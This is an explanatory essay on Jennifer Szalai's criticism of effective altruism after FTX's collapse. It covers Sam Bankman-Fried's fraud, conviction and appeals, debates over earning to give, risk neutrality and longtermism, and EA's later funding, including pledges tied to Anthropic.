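# Jennifer Szalai on effective altruism after the FTX collapse

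## Szalai, the FTX collapse and what she wrote about it

Jennifer Szalai has been the nonfiction book critic of The New York Times since January 2018. A Canadian by birth, she studied political science and peace and conflict at the University of Toronto and earned a master's degree in international relations at the London School of Economics. She was a senior editor for reviews at Harper's Magazine during the 2000s and later spent four years as an editor at The New York Times Book Review. In an essay from around December 2022, she argued that the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had put effective altruism and longtermism on the defensive. She wrote about him again ten months later, when she reviewed *Going Infinite*, the journalist Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried's rise and fall.

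Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others most, and to act on it. Gizmodo (2022) described it as using the scientific method to get the most out of charitable giving. A donor who thinks this way compares how much good a given sum would do for different causes, and may well fund health care in a distant country instead of a museum at home.

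Some people in the movement practise earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. They reason that a well-paid trader can fund several charity employees and so may do more good than by becoming one. Bankman-Fried summed up effective altruism as "get filthy rich, for charity's sake", in a line Gizmodo took from the news site Axios.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, or, in its strong version, the first priority. Many effective altruists hold some form of this view, though a person can give to malaria charities all their life without holding it. The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making fund for projects meant to secure humanity's long-term future, combined longtermism with earning to give. It started in February 2022 with plans to give away at least $100 million and perhaps $1 billion,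 according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*.

### The rise and fall of FTX

Bankman-Fried's link with the movement goes back to 2012, when William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, was speaking on university campuses for 80,000 Hours. MacAskill had set up the organisation to advise people on doing good through their careers. He described their first meeting in one of two podcast interviews about FTX that he announced in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024). In Swell AI's *Transcript for #361 — Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*, he recalls that someone put them in touch, probably because Bankman-Fried was active on an internet forum about utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. They had lunch, and Bankman-Fried came to the talk. He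 was considering several careers at the time, including politics.

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital gave a more colourful account in a profile of Bankman-Fried, part of which a blog reproduced as *Sequoia Capital on how William MacAskill and Sam Bankman-Fried met* (2022). In this version MacAskill sits at a café table in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and presents earning to give as an investment whose return is lives saved. If it costs $2,000 to save a life in the developing world, a million dollars saves 500 people, a billion saves half a million, and a trillion could in theory save half a billion. The sums assume that saving a life always costs $2,000, which is implausible at that scale because donors would use up the cheapest opportunities first. But they do show why a young man with a talent for trading might conclude that he could never make too much money.

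Bankman-Fried ran Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, from its founding in 2017 until 2021, and FTX from its founding in 2019. Judge Barrington Parker described how the two firms worked together in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), taking the trial evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, as appeal courts do after a conviction. By 2022 FTX's customers were trading $10 billion to $15 billion a day. Alameda was the largest customer and also the exchange's main market maker, which stood ready to buy and sell at quoted prices so that others could always trade. In return FTX gave it a large line of credit and let it run negative balances.

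Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had gone much further than this, writing "special privileges" into the exchange's code that gave Alameda a $65 billion credit line and unlimited withdrawals. Some of the money that customers thought they were depositing with FTX went into Alameda's bank account. Most of Alameda's assets were cryptocurrencies. As these lost value, its net worth fell from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion in June 2022, and its lenders began to recall their loans. Caroline Ellison, then Alameda's chief executive, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' money and to send one lender a false balance sheet. Parker also listed investments, political contributions, real estate and a lavish way of life, but not charity, among the uses of customers' funds.

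On 2 November 2022 a cryptocurrency news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. Bankman-Fried assured the public on Twitter that FTX and its assets were fine. FTX could not meet the withdrawals, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy under a new chief executive.

The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, as Reynolds reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). In a statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had paid for their work. They condemned any deception by FTX's leadership but said they did not yet have a full picture, and they warned that the fund would probably fail to honour many grants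 it had promised. MacAskill was one of the five who signed. A decade earlier, he had pitched earning to give to Bankman-Fried, which helped to bring about the fund.

A grand jury indicted Bankman-Fried in December 2022. In November 2023, after a four-week trial, a jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, as Neumeister reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026).

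Bankman-Fried has fought the verdict, mainly by arguing that the money was never gone. He told the jury that he believed Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by $10 billion, even after counting the $8 billion it owed FTX. Some of FTX's investments did pay off after the bankruptcy. White noted in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that one of them, a stake in the AI company Anthropic, substantially helped to repay customers. The courts have held that none of this affects his guilt. Kaplan instructed the jury that if Bankman-Fried had deceived people to get their money, even for a time, "no amount of honest belief" that they would eventually benefit could excuse him.

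Kaplan refused Bankman-Fried a new trial on 28 April 2026, as Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026) reported, and on 12 June the appeal court upheld the conviction, the sentence and the forfeiture. That same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). On 10 September he took his case to the Supreme Court. He asked whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a prosecution of this kind and whether the forfeiture is constitutional, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. Jeffrey Fisher, a Supreme Court lawyer, told CNN that the victims had not lost money, a remark quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026). Kaplan had said at the sentencing that Bankman-Fried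 deserved no credit for whatever customers and investors might later recover.

### The essay of December 2022

Szalai's essay dates from the first weeks after the bankruptcy, when Bankman-Fried had at most been indicted and the verdict was almost a year away. She argued that his fall had put effective altruism and longtermism on the defensive, and she drew on *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's 2022 book making the case for longtermism to general readers. This account is based on a summary of the essay's thesis, not its full text.

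Szalai's thesis is hard to dispute as a claim about the movement's standing, since the Future Fund's own staff were apologising to their grantees before FTX had filed for bankruptcy. On its own, the thesis doesn't show whether the movement's ideas deserved to suffer along with its reputation, because people can be on the defensive either because they are wrong or because someone they trusted has disgraced them.

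### The review of *Going Infinite*

Szalai's *Bankman-Fried* (2023) appeared in October 2023, just after the trial had opened. The version that the Indian daily Business Standard carried under licence from the Times, apparently shortened, is mainly about Michael Lewis. Szalai admires his storytelling and comic timing, and says his books normally have an unsung hero, such as a dedicated public servant or a contrarian investor who sees through the hype. Bankman-Fried was meant to be the next one. A friend who was about to close a deal with him had asked Lewis to look him over, and after their first meeting, at the end of 2021, Lewis "was totally sold" and told the friend to go ahead. Szalai finds "zombie traces" of that project in the finished book, a year after events should have ended it.

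Her main charge is that Lewis observed FTX up close in the Bahamas in the months before the collapse and "could apparently see nothing." Lewis himself writes that even in the last days of October 2022 a visitor could have ransacked the place without getting "the faintest sense" that something was wrong. Szalai uses the phrase against him, pointing out that in April of that year Bankman-Fried had "all but admitted" to the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine in an interview that the cryptocurrency industry resembled a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The crypto crash had also begun earlier in the year.

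The interview was public, and Lewis, who was following Bankman-Fried around, had every reason to ask him about it. But as Szalai describes it, the interview concerned the economics of the crypto industry. Bankman-Fried went to prison for secretly using his customers' deposits, which he hid with falsified records, and Lewis could not have inferred that from a candid remark about crypto in general. Comments under the Future Fund team's resignation post are unverified and so weak evidence, but they point the same way. One commenter, who claimed to have left Alameda in its early days, thought that anyone who had heard Bankman-Fried on a podcast could tell how large his appetite for risk was. Another had heard from almost everyone they asked that he lied more than most people do, yet none of those people had expected fraud on a wide scale. Szalai therefore has good reason to fault Lewis for a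 lack of suspicion, though it is much less clear that a more suspicious writer would have found the hole in the accounts.

She also objects to how the book treats Bankman-Fried after FTX collapsed. Lewis lets him explain his theories of the collapse at length and insist that his intentions were always pure. He occasionally quotes former subordinates, including a woman who recalls that "he made me try to believe it was an accounting error". Szalai thinks a fly-on-the-wall approach suits most subjects, but not a billionaire charged with defrauding those who trusted him. Lewis reports without much surprise, for instance, that Bankman-Fried planned to give the Republican senator Mitch McConnell $15 million to $30 million to defeat Trump-aligned candidates in Senate races. "To save democracy?" Szalai asks. Near the end of her review, she quotes Christina Rolle, the chief financial regulator of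 the Bahamas, who told Lewis that Bankman-Fried played people "like a board game".

In the review, Szalai brings up effective altruism to help explain why so many people believed Bankman-Fried. She writes that he had long presented himself as "a different kind of crypto guy". He was a vegan who slept on a beanbag by his desk, and he had gone into crypto as an effective altruist, to make enormous amounts of money for worthy causes. At their first meeting he told Lewis that he needed "infinity dollars" to deal with existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Szalai's example is an apocalypse started by artificial intelligence. Lewis was intrigued by the contrast between such a large ambition and the dishevelled person describing it. In Szalai's view, both became part of "the billionaire's brand", and his "supposed do-gooder intentions"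 made that brand more appealing.

The word "supposed" leaves open whether Bankman-Fried was faking his altruism or meant it and found that it was also good for business. Szalai's criticism of Lewis holds either way, because the altruistic brand would have disarmed a reporter equally well. But the difference matters a lot for effective altruism. If he was faking, his case mostly shows that the movement's language was useful to a cynic, but a sincere believer who stole in order to give would raise a harder question about what he had been taught to believe.

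Szalai criticizes Bankman-Fried for using good causes to win trust, and a writer for continuing to trust him, but she says very little about effective altruism itself. The Business Standard text uses the words "effective altruist" once, to describe Bankman-Fried, and mentions existential risk only as his reason for wanting the money. It does not mention MacAskill or longtermism. She does not ask whether a risk from AI could justify spending on a vast scale, or whether earning to give tempts people to cut corners. She makes "infinity dollars" sound absurd, but the absurdity is in Bankman-Fried's phrasing, and someone who thinks the danger from AI is real could laugh at it too.

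## What a donor's fraud shows about a movement

Articles about FTX in late 2022 often moved straight from the fraud to several conclusions about effective altruism (EA). For example, Axios' *The hit to effective altruism* said that Bankman-Fried had professed his belief in EA "largely for selfish reasons", that EA should have relied on him much less, and that the weakness of pursuing unlikely outcomes with a positive expected value had become "very obvious". (Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.) The first conclusion weakens the third, because if Bankman-Fried only pretended to believe in EA, his downfall reveals little about how sincere effective altruists weigh their bets.

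To show that EA's ideas caused the fraud, a critic has to show that Bankman-Fried believed them, that he acted on them when he took his customers' money, and that they actually recommend doing so, since people can misread any doctrine. Another criticism is that EA's institutions were too dependent on one donor to question him. This could be true even if he never believed EA's ideas, so long as the movement needed his money, people in it had grounds for suspicion, and the need for money kept them from acting. EA's defenders say that the fraud embarrasses the movement but proves nothing about its ideas. They assume that one can judge an idea apart from the people who profess it, and that EA's ideas did not encourage what he did.

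Szalai's thesis that EA and longtermism were on the defensive is compatible with any of these claims, since it concerns only the movement's standing.

### Cowen's bet

The best evidence for blaming the ideas is an interview Bankman-Fried gave the economist Tyler Cowen ten months before the collapse, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022). He agreed that he was a "fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian", a follower of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Cowen asked whether such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means choosing by expected value alone, however likely ruin is. Bankman-Fried answered, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about."

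Cowen then proposed a game in which each round has a 51% chance of doubling the world, by creating a second Earth somewhere else, and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Each round multiplies the expected number of worlds by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22, but the chance that any world survives is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%. The average comes entirely from the roughly one in 840 players who survive all ten rounds and end up with 1,024 worlds. A risk-neutral player has the same reason to play the eleventh round as the first, and if they keep playing, the expected value grows without limit while the chance of survival falls towards zero.

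Cowen asked Bankman-Fried, "Don't I just St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence?", referring to an old puzzle about a gamble of infinite expected value that hardly anyone would pay much to enter. Bankman-Fried accepted the hypothetical with some caveats, such as that the two Earths must not interact, because humanity might have settled the second one anyway. He replied that one might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence". At the sentencing in 2024, Judge Kaplan called him a man "willing to flip a coin" over "the continued existence of life on earth". *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) reprinted the exchange beneath a report of the judge's words.

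Risk neutrality is less strange in charity than it looks in this game. Most people would get less out of a second million dollars than out of the first, so playing safe with one's own money makes sense. But twice as many bed nets protect about twice as many children, at least until the best opportunities run out. A donor who can either give $1 billion for certain or take a 10% chance of giving $15 billion has some reason to gamble, since the gamble is worth $1.5 billion on average. As a real example, Axios mentions that charity evaluators such as GiveWell can support deworming programmes they think probably don't work, if the cost is low enough and the possible benefits are large enough.

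A failed deworming programme wastes a donor's money that might have done good elsewhere, but when FTX failed, its customers faced losing savings they had never agreed to bet. Cowen's game is more like FTX, because the player stakes everyone's life without asking them. Someone who would really play it has already given up a good deal of ordinary morality, which makes the interview more damning than if it had revealed only a willingness to bet on unlikely outcomes.

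But risk neutrality still doesn't justify fraud. It is a way of ranking options, and a trader can use it while considering only honest ones. To justify taking customers' deposits on that basis, Bankman-Fried would have had to believe that the theft had a positive expected value even after counting the customers' losses, the chance of discovery and the damage to the causes he supported. He would also have had to believe that the customers' right to their own money didn't rule out the theft if its expected value was positive.

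MacAskill argued that EA does treat it as an obstacle. *A personal statement on FTX* (MacAskill, 2022), written just after FTX filed for bankruptcy, said that the community had for years emphasised integrity, honesty and respect for common-sense moral constraints. "A clear-thinking EA should strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning," he wrote. He pointed to passages in *What We Owe the Future*, to Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and to an essay by GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky on the dangers of maximisation. All of these predate the bankruptcy, so he did not invent the rule in response to it.

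Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) raised the question of how a movement that began in utilitarianism could accurately claim to emphasise moral constraints. In a 2017 article on harmful careers, MacAskill and his colleague Benjamin Todd had argued against doing harm for the sake of a greater good, while allowing that extraordinary circumstances might justify exceptions. Most people would allow a few exceptions too, but a man who thinks he is about to save the world may well consider his circumstances extraordinary. MacAskill warned that anyone who thinks they are the exception is fooling themselves.

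Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine relief inspired much of EA, took a different view in Common Dreams' *Has FTX Debacle Discredited Effective Altruism* (2022). He was replying to Sigal Samuel of Vox, who had speculated that Bankman-Fried might have reasoned that the ends justify the means, and to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, who had described, without endorsing, the view that utilitarianism "will always end up justifying wicked means". Singer thinks ends sometimes do justify means, and that nearly everyone agrees, since we honour people who lied to the Gestapo to protect Jews. He also defends Booker T. Washington, who misled white donors about what his Black students were learning so that the donors would keep paying for it. But he calls Bankman-Fried's deception "unnecessary and unjustified", and says wise utilitarians know that dishonesty is inherently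 risky.

On Singer's argument, this fraud was wrong mainly because it was a bad bet, and that would do little to dissuade Bankman-Fried. Someone who would accept a 49% chance of destroying the world for a 2% gain in expected value won't be deterred by hearing that a plan is risky. MacAskill's appeal to constraints is stronger because it doesn't depend on the odds. It is unclear how firmly the movement taught those constraints to Bankman-Fried, its most famous donor.

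There is also little sign that Bankman-Fried did any such calculation. Soon after the collapse, the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper told him in messages that he was very good at talking about ethics for someone who saw it all as a game. He replied that he had to be, because "it's what reputations are made of." The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Effective altruism and Sam Bankman-Fried share a fundamental flaw* recounts that he also told her "each individual decision seemed fine" at FTX and that he hadn't realised how big their sum was until the end. The first remark suggests he was cynical, and the second that he drifted into disaster. Neither deserves much trust, since he had reasons to play down deliberate wrongdoing, but neither describes a utilitarian who worked out that theft would do the most good. His views on risk may well explain why he let Alameda borrow so heavily, but they explain much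 less about why he lied when the loans came due.

Matthews (2022) blamed both the ideas and the institutions of effective altruism (EA) in *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, published in Vox on 12 December. The subheading attributed the collapse to "profound philosophical errors", and Matthews criticised a utilitarianism without guardrails. But he did not blame earning to give, billionaires' money or longtermism as such. He found EA's culture immature and short-sighted, and wanted it to learn from older foundations such as Ford and Rockefeller, with their accountants and human resources departments. Effective altruists replied that the money had gone missing at FTX, which EA's charities did not govern, so better accounting at the Future Fund would not have protected customers' deposits. They were right, but Matthews's advice could still have made the movement more careful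 about whom it celebrated.

### Dependence on a donor

Critics were worried about donors' power before the scandal. In October 2022, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* described EA as consolidating decisions among a small set of technocrats. Its opening example was Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate in Oregon who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections. He had $11 million in support from a political committee that Bankman-Fried had set up.

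Carla Zoe Cremer, a research scholar at the same institute, complained that summer to Gideon Lewis-Kraus of The New Yorker that everyone now had to listen to three-hour podcasts with Bankman-Fried "because he's the one with all the money". Timothy Noah repeated her complaint in The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism*. Noah himself charged that EA "tiptoes past targets likely to offend billionaires". On the Effective Altruism Forum he found five posts about economic inequality, 39 about blockchain technology and 205 about the welfare of wild animals. The count gives his charge some support, though it probably misses posts about global poverty that don't mention inequality.

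Another of his examples is weaker. A doctoral student had posted an essay arguing that inequality was a problem for EA. After an employee of Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder, found an error in his spreadsheet, the student changed the title to call it a "(small)" problem. He may have been responding to pressure from a funder, but he may equally have been correcting a mistake.

By Noah's figures, Bankman-Fried was the smaller of the movement's two main donors. He had pledged $160 million through the Future Fund, while Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had given more than $440 million through Open Philanthropy, though there had been talk of Bankman-Fried's fund giving as much as $1 billion. Mounk nevertheless writes in *The problem with effective altruism* that most of the movement's core institutions had come to rely on Bankman-Fried's philanthropy, and that many of its intellectual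 leaders were his close friends.

After the collapse, Lewis-Kraus reported that senior EA figures met at a small, invitation-only annual gathering and discussed threats to the movement's reputation in a private Slack group. Some of the messages he obtained contained warnings about Bankman-Fried. MacAskill told him that he did not recall seeing them and that, if there was a fraud, he "had no clue about it". A leader whose projects depend on a donor has an obvious incentive to treat such a warning as a publicity problem, but that doesn't prove that anyone did so.

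Readers of MacAskill's statement offered further evidence, none of it verified. A man who identified himself as the husband of Tara Mac Aulay, a co-founder of Alameda and former president of the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote that she and many others had split from Bankman-Fried in early 2018, at least in part over his business ethics. Another reader thought it very unlikely that MacAskill was unaware of those concerns, and wanted him to explain why he had stayed so close to Bankman-Fried. A third quoted a friend in crypto trading who noted in August 2022 that there was "barely any divide between the exchange and the trading firm". Customers' money was in fact passing from one to the other.

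Some readers objected that professional traders and investors had missed the fraud too, with far more money at stake. If people who could have demanded to see the accounts were deceived, dependence on donations can't fully explain why the movement was too. Even a suspicious charity could hardly have found the secret credit line in FTX's code, but it could have declined to make Bankman-Fried the face of the movement while it had doubts about him.

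Táíwò and Stein, in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, argue that the problem goes beyond any one donor, so their criticism would be just as good if FTX had been an honest business. In philanthropy "the haves give, the have-nots receive", and a funder who dislikes an organisation's direction can withdraw the money. Effective altruism was supposed to restrain donors by discouraging wasteful giving. In their view it gave the rich new tools instead, because a calculation about the far future can make a billionaire's pet project look rigorous. MacAskill recruited at MIT, promoted earning to give and acted as a go-between for two of the richest men on the planet. This was a sensible way to court funders, but it also ensured that the movement's agenda would stay close to their interests. Táíwò and Stein are sympathetic to proposals to give the people affected by charities some control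 over the money.

### Judging the idea apart from the man

The Washington Post's editorial board concluded that one "allegedly fraudulent operator" did not discredit the whole movement, most of whose members had reacted with fury and quickly repudiated him. The board reached this conclusion despite disliking longtermism, which it called "an arid conception of giving". But it also praised effective altruists for reflecting on "the flaws in their thinking that might have led to this outcome". That partly concedes the critics' point, because if such flaws might have led to the fraud, the fraud may reflect on the movement's ideas as well as its reputation.

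Rocky Schwartz, the director of Effective Altruism NYC, offered a broader defence in *Is Effective Altruism Now Defective?*, a report for New York magazine (van Zuylen-Wood, 2022). She said that every bad actor in history has managed to hide behind some generally positive ideology. That may be true, but it would excuse all ideologies equally, including any that do lead people to cause harm.

The economist John Quiggin (2023), in *In defence of effective altruism*, made the argument more carefully a year later. He wrote that the worst form of ad hominem argument is "someone bad asserts p, therefore p ...". He was defending the idea of effective altruism, not the movement. As he states it, the idea is that anyone who wants to help poor people should give them what they most need, which is usually money. Most economic research on welfare and development aid already assumes this. Scharpf (2026),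 in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, is hostile to the movement but agrees with him about the origins of the idea. She credits it to development economists such as Esther Duflo, Abhijit Banerjee and Michael Kremer, who won a Nobel Prize for testing anti-poverty programmes in randomised trials. The events at FTX do not affect the results of those trials.

Quiggin's readers pointed out that this defence covers little of EA. One noted that EA asks people to do whatever helps the most for the money, a far more demanding principle that would rule out much giving to the poor in rich countries. Another accused the movement of retreating to a banal point about efficiency whenever someone attacked its bolder conclusions. Quiggin's argument defends cash transfers and bed nets, which few critics of FTX had attacked, but risk neutrality and the priority of the far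 future need separate defences.

### The movement's money in 2025 and 2026

EA is no longer on the defensive in the way Szalai described. In October, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) wrote in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that after "briefly fading into the background" it was back in the news, this time in a feud with the Trump administration. The Department of Defense had posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". The Economist ran a cover story on the movement, as Shultz (2026) noted with dismay in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. The AI company Anthropic, several of whose founders have ties to EA, went public on 19 November. Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama about Bankman-Fried and Ellison, on the same day.

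The sums pledged at Anthropic are much larger than anything Bankman-Fried promised. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* put the company's valuation at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company has pledged 5% of its shares, which would be worth $75 billion at that valuation, to a public benefit fund. Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) reports that about half of the staff take part in a donation-matching programme. Much of this money may never reach EA organisations. Anthropic has said it might use its fund to address AI's effects on the labour market, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he is not an effective altruist. His sister and co-founder Daniela has called EA "a bit of an outdated term". Shultz doesn't believe either of them, and points out that Daniela is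 married to Karnofsky.

For now, the dominant EA funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Jacob Davis examined its spending in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). Of roughly $840 million in grants in 2025, nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. Davis argues that much of the AI money supports conferences, think tanks and fellowships for other effective altruists. Whether the work deserves the money depends on how serious the risk is, but a movement in which one funder pays so many of the likely critics still has the weakness that FTX exposed.

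The movement has done some self-examination. In November 2022 MacAskill wrote that he had probably been wrong to see worries about the misuse of EA's ideas as speculative, and that the community needed to consider how to prevent a repetition. An employee of the research organisation Forethought has since listed MacAskill's comments about Bankman-Fried from before the bankruptcy and asked readers to send in any that were missing. The list is a candid record of one leader's judgement, but it doesn't address who should vet large donors or how warnings about them should be handled.

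Those questions will matter if Anthropic's staff become major donors. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, repeats a former employee's recollection that an interviewer asked whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said he couldn't tell whether the job depended on his answer. Many employees giving separately are a safer source of funds than one man with a foundation, because they are unlikely to all stop funding a charity that annoys them. But their fortunes all depend on one company's share price. A charity that relied on them could lose most of its income at once, as the Future Fund's grantees did, and would have a reason to soften its criticism of the company.

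The prospect of money has not silenced everyone so far. Davis reports that some effective altruists are disillusioned with Anthropic, that some complain safety research speeds up the technology it is meant to make safe, and that there was an uproar when Manifund, an EA fundraising body, hired Caroline Ellison. Cremer had also spoken up in 2022, but Bankman-Fried remained the movement's best-known donor until the week FTX collapsed.

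## Longtermism and the priority given to AI risk

In *What We Owe the Future*, published a few months before FTX collapsed, MacAskill rests the case for longtermism on three premises: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. None of these premises depends on the character of Sam Bankman-Fried, who funded the FTX Future Fund.

### The three premises

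To support the first premise, MacAskill imagines a hiker who drops a glass bottle and leaves the shards on the trail. He thinks that if a child later cuts herself on them, it makes no difference whether this happens next week or a century from now. He allows that people may give extra weight to family and friends, and may owe something to contemporaries whose work benefits them. His argument requires only that future people matter significantly.

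The second premise rests on arithmetic. If humans last about a million years, as a typical mammalian species does, and the population stays at its present size, 80 trillion people are still to come, or ten thousand for every person alive today. If humans last 500 million years, the ratio is a million to one. MacAskill doesn't predict either future, but even a modest chance of a very long one makes the expected number of future people enormous.

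The third premise is the hardest to establish. Plant (2023), reviewing MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*, explains that MacAskill judges an effect on the future by how good or bad it is, how long it lasts, and whether it would have happened anyway. MacAskill's longest historical example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant doubts this, because in other rights movements many people seem to have had the same ideas around the same time. He adds that even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, that is a short time compared with the million years the book is about.

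Extinction suits MacAskill's purpose better because it is permanent. Preventing it would still make a difference a million years later, if humanity also survived every later danger. MacAskill also suggests that civilisation can still be changed now but may soon become fixed in whatever form we leave it. The arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities, could make our time especially important.

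Plant also argues that MacAskill's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but it doesn't follow that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. To show that the long-term future is a key priority, MacAskill would have to compare it with other causes such as global poverty, which he doesn't do in the book.

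### The further step to strong longtermism

MacAskill had attempted that comparison in an academic paper with the philosopher Hilary Greaves, *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), which defends the view that our actions today matter most for their effects on the far future. According to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, this view also needs the premise that we can improve the far future so predictably and so cheaply that the benefit exceeds anything we could do for the present.

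"The Case for Strong Longtermism" supports its claim with estimates. It argues that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future people is at least 10²⁴. Spending $250 billion on health systems might cut the risk of extinction over the next century by about one in 2.2 million, and spending $1.2 billion to find the remaining large asteroids might cut it by one in 300 billion. The middle column below shows the expected lives saved divided by the cost. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with 10¹⁴ future people, which assumes a 0.1% chance of surviving on Earth for another billion years with ten billion lives a century.

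| Use of $100 | Expected lives saved if 10²⁴ are to come | Expected lives saved if 10¹⁴ are to come |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic prevention | about 200 million | about 0.02 |
| Asteroid detection | about 300,000 | about 0.00003 |
| Best near-term charities | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With the smaller population estimate, pandemic prevention does slightly worse than the best near-term charities, and asteroid detection does about 900 times worse. The larger population estimate assumes some chance that humanity will settle space or create digital minds. A reader who considers only human beings on Earth could accept all three of MacAskill's premises and still find these two examples unconvincing. The paper's other main proposal, guiding the development of superintelligent AI, might be more cost-effective, but its effects are even harder to estimate.

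Greaves and MacAskill then move from what would be best to what we ought to do. They argue that we should take an action with much better effects than the alternatives if it requires little sacrifice and violates no serious moral constraint. Their argument supports donating to pandemic prevention but not taking customers' deposits to fund the donation.

Even supporters disagree about how far the conclusion extends. Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, argues that it may hold for fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. Greaves and Christian Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, hold that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view and reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive form is true.

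### An illustrative grant

In an invented example, a donor with $1 million could fund a grant that cuts the risk of human extinction by one in a billion, with 10¹⁵ future people at stake. In expectation, the grant saves 10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁶ (one million) lives. The donor could instead give to global health, where saving a child's life costs about $5,000, according to a GiveWell figure cited in Chappell's *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023). At that rate, $1 million saves 200 lives, so the grant looks 5,000 times better.

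Researchers can check the $5,000 against what happens to real children. The other two numbers are guesses, and the grant's whole advantage comes from them. If the grant cuts the risk by one in 10 trillion, it saves only 100 expected lives, fewer than the health charity would. The result is the same if each guess is a hundred times too high. Nobody knows how to tell a reduction of one in a billion from one in 10 trillion. The grant might even raise the risk, for instance by speeding up a dangerous technology, and then the same multiplication would yield a million expected deaths.

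Yet a donor can doubt the guesses and still favor the grant over the health charity. A donor who thinks the grant is equally likely to work as described or do nothing should still expect it to save 500,000 lives on average. To prefer the health charity on expected value alone, they would have to be more than 99.98% sure that the grant does nothing. Because a poorly supported number can dominate the decision in this way, many critics object to the method as well as the guesses.

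### Objections and replies

Chasing tiny probabilities of enormous benefits seems fanatical to many people. Thornley gives the example of spending $1 billion to make superintelligent AI safe, for a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the money could almost certainly help many people now. Cowen's double-or-nothing game relied on similar arithmetic, though a donor to AI safety risks their own money rather than everyone else's lives.

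Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most pressing objections. They reply that refusing such bets also has implausible consequences. In a series of gambles, each might have a slightly lower chance of success than the last but a vastly larger prize. Anyone who takes the first gamble and refuses the last must at some point turn down a vastly larger prize because the chance of winning it is slightly lower. They also reply that the probabilities may not be so small. That would answer the objection for some projects but not others, and it would not settle disputes about a grant like the one above, where each side has only its own guess.

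Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami and a forceful defender of EA, says that many effective altruists support speculative work on existential risk because "almost any reasonable assignment of values" favours it. This doesn't directly answer the point about tiny probabilities. One in 10 trillion isn't an obviously unreasonable estimate of what a single grant achieves, and in the example it reverses the result.

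He also responds to the complaint that longtermists neglect people who are suffering now. He thinks most readers of philosophy already reject the idea that charity begins at home, because a child dying of malaria overseas matters as much as one nearby. Distance in time seems no more important to him than distance in space. Plant sees a difference, because people overseas exist whatever we do, while most people of the far future may never exist, and it is unclear how anyone can benefit or harm a hypothetical person.

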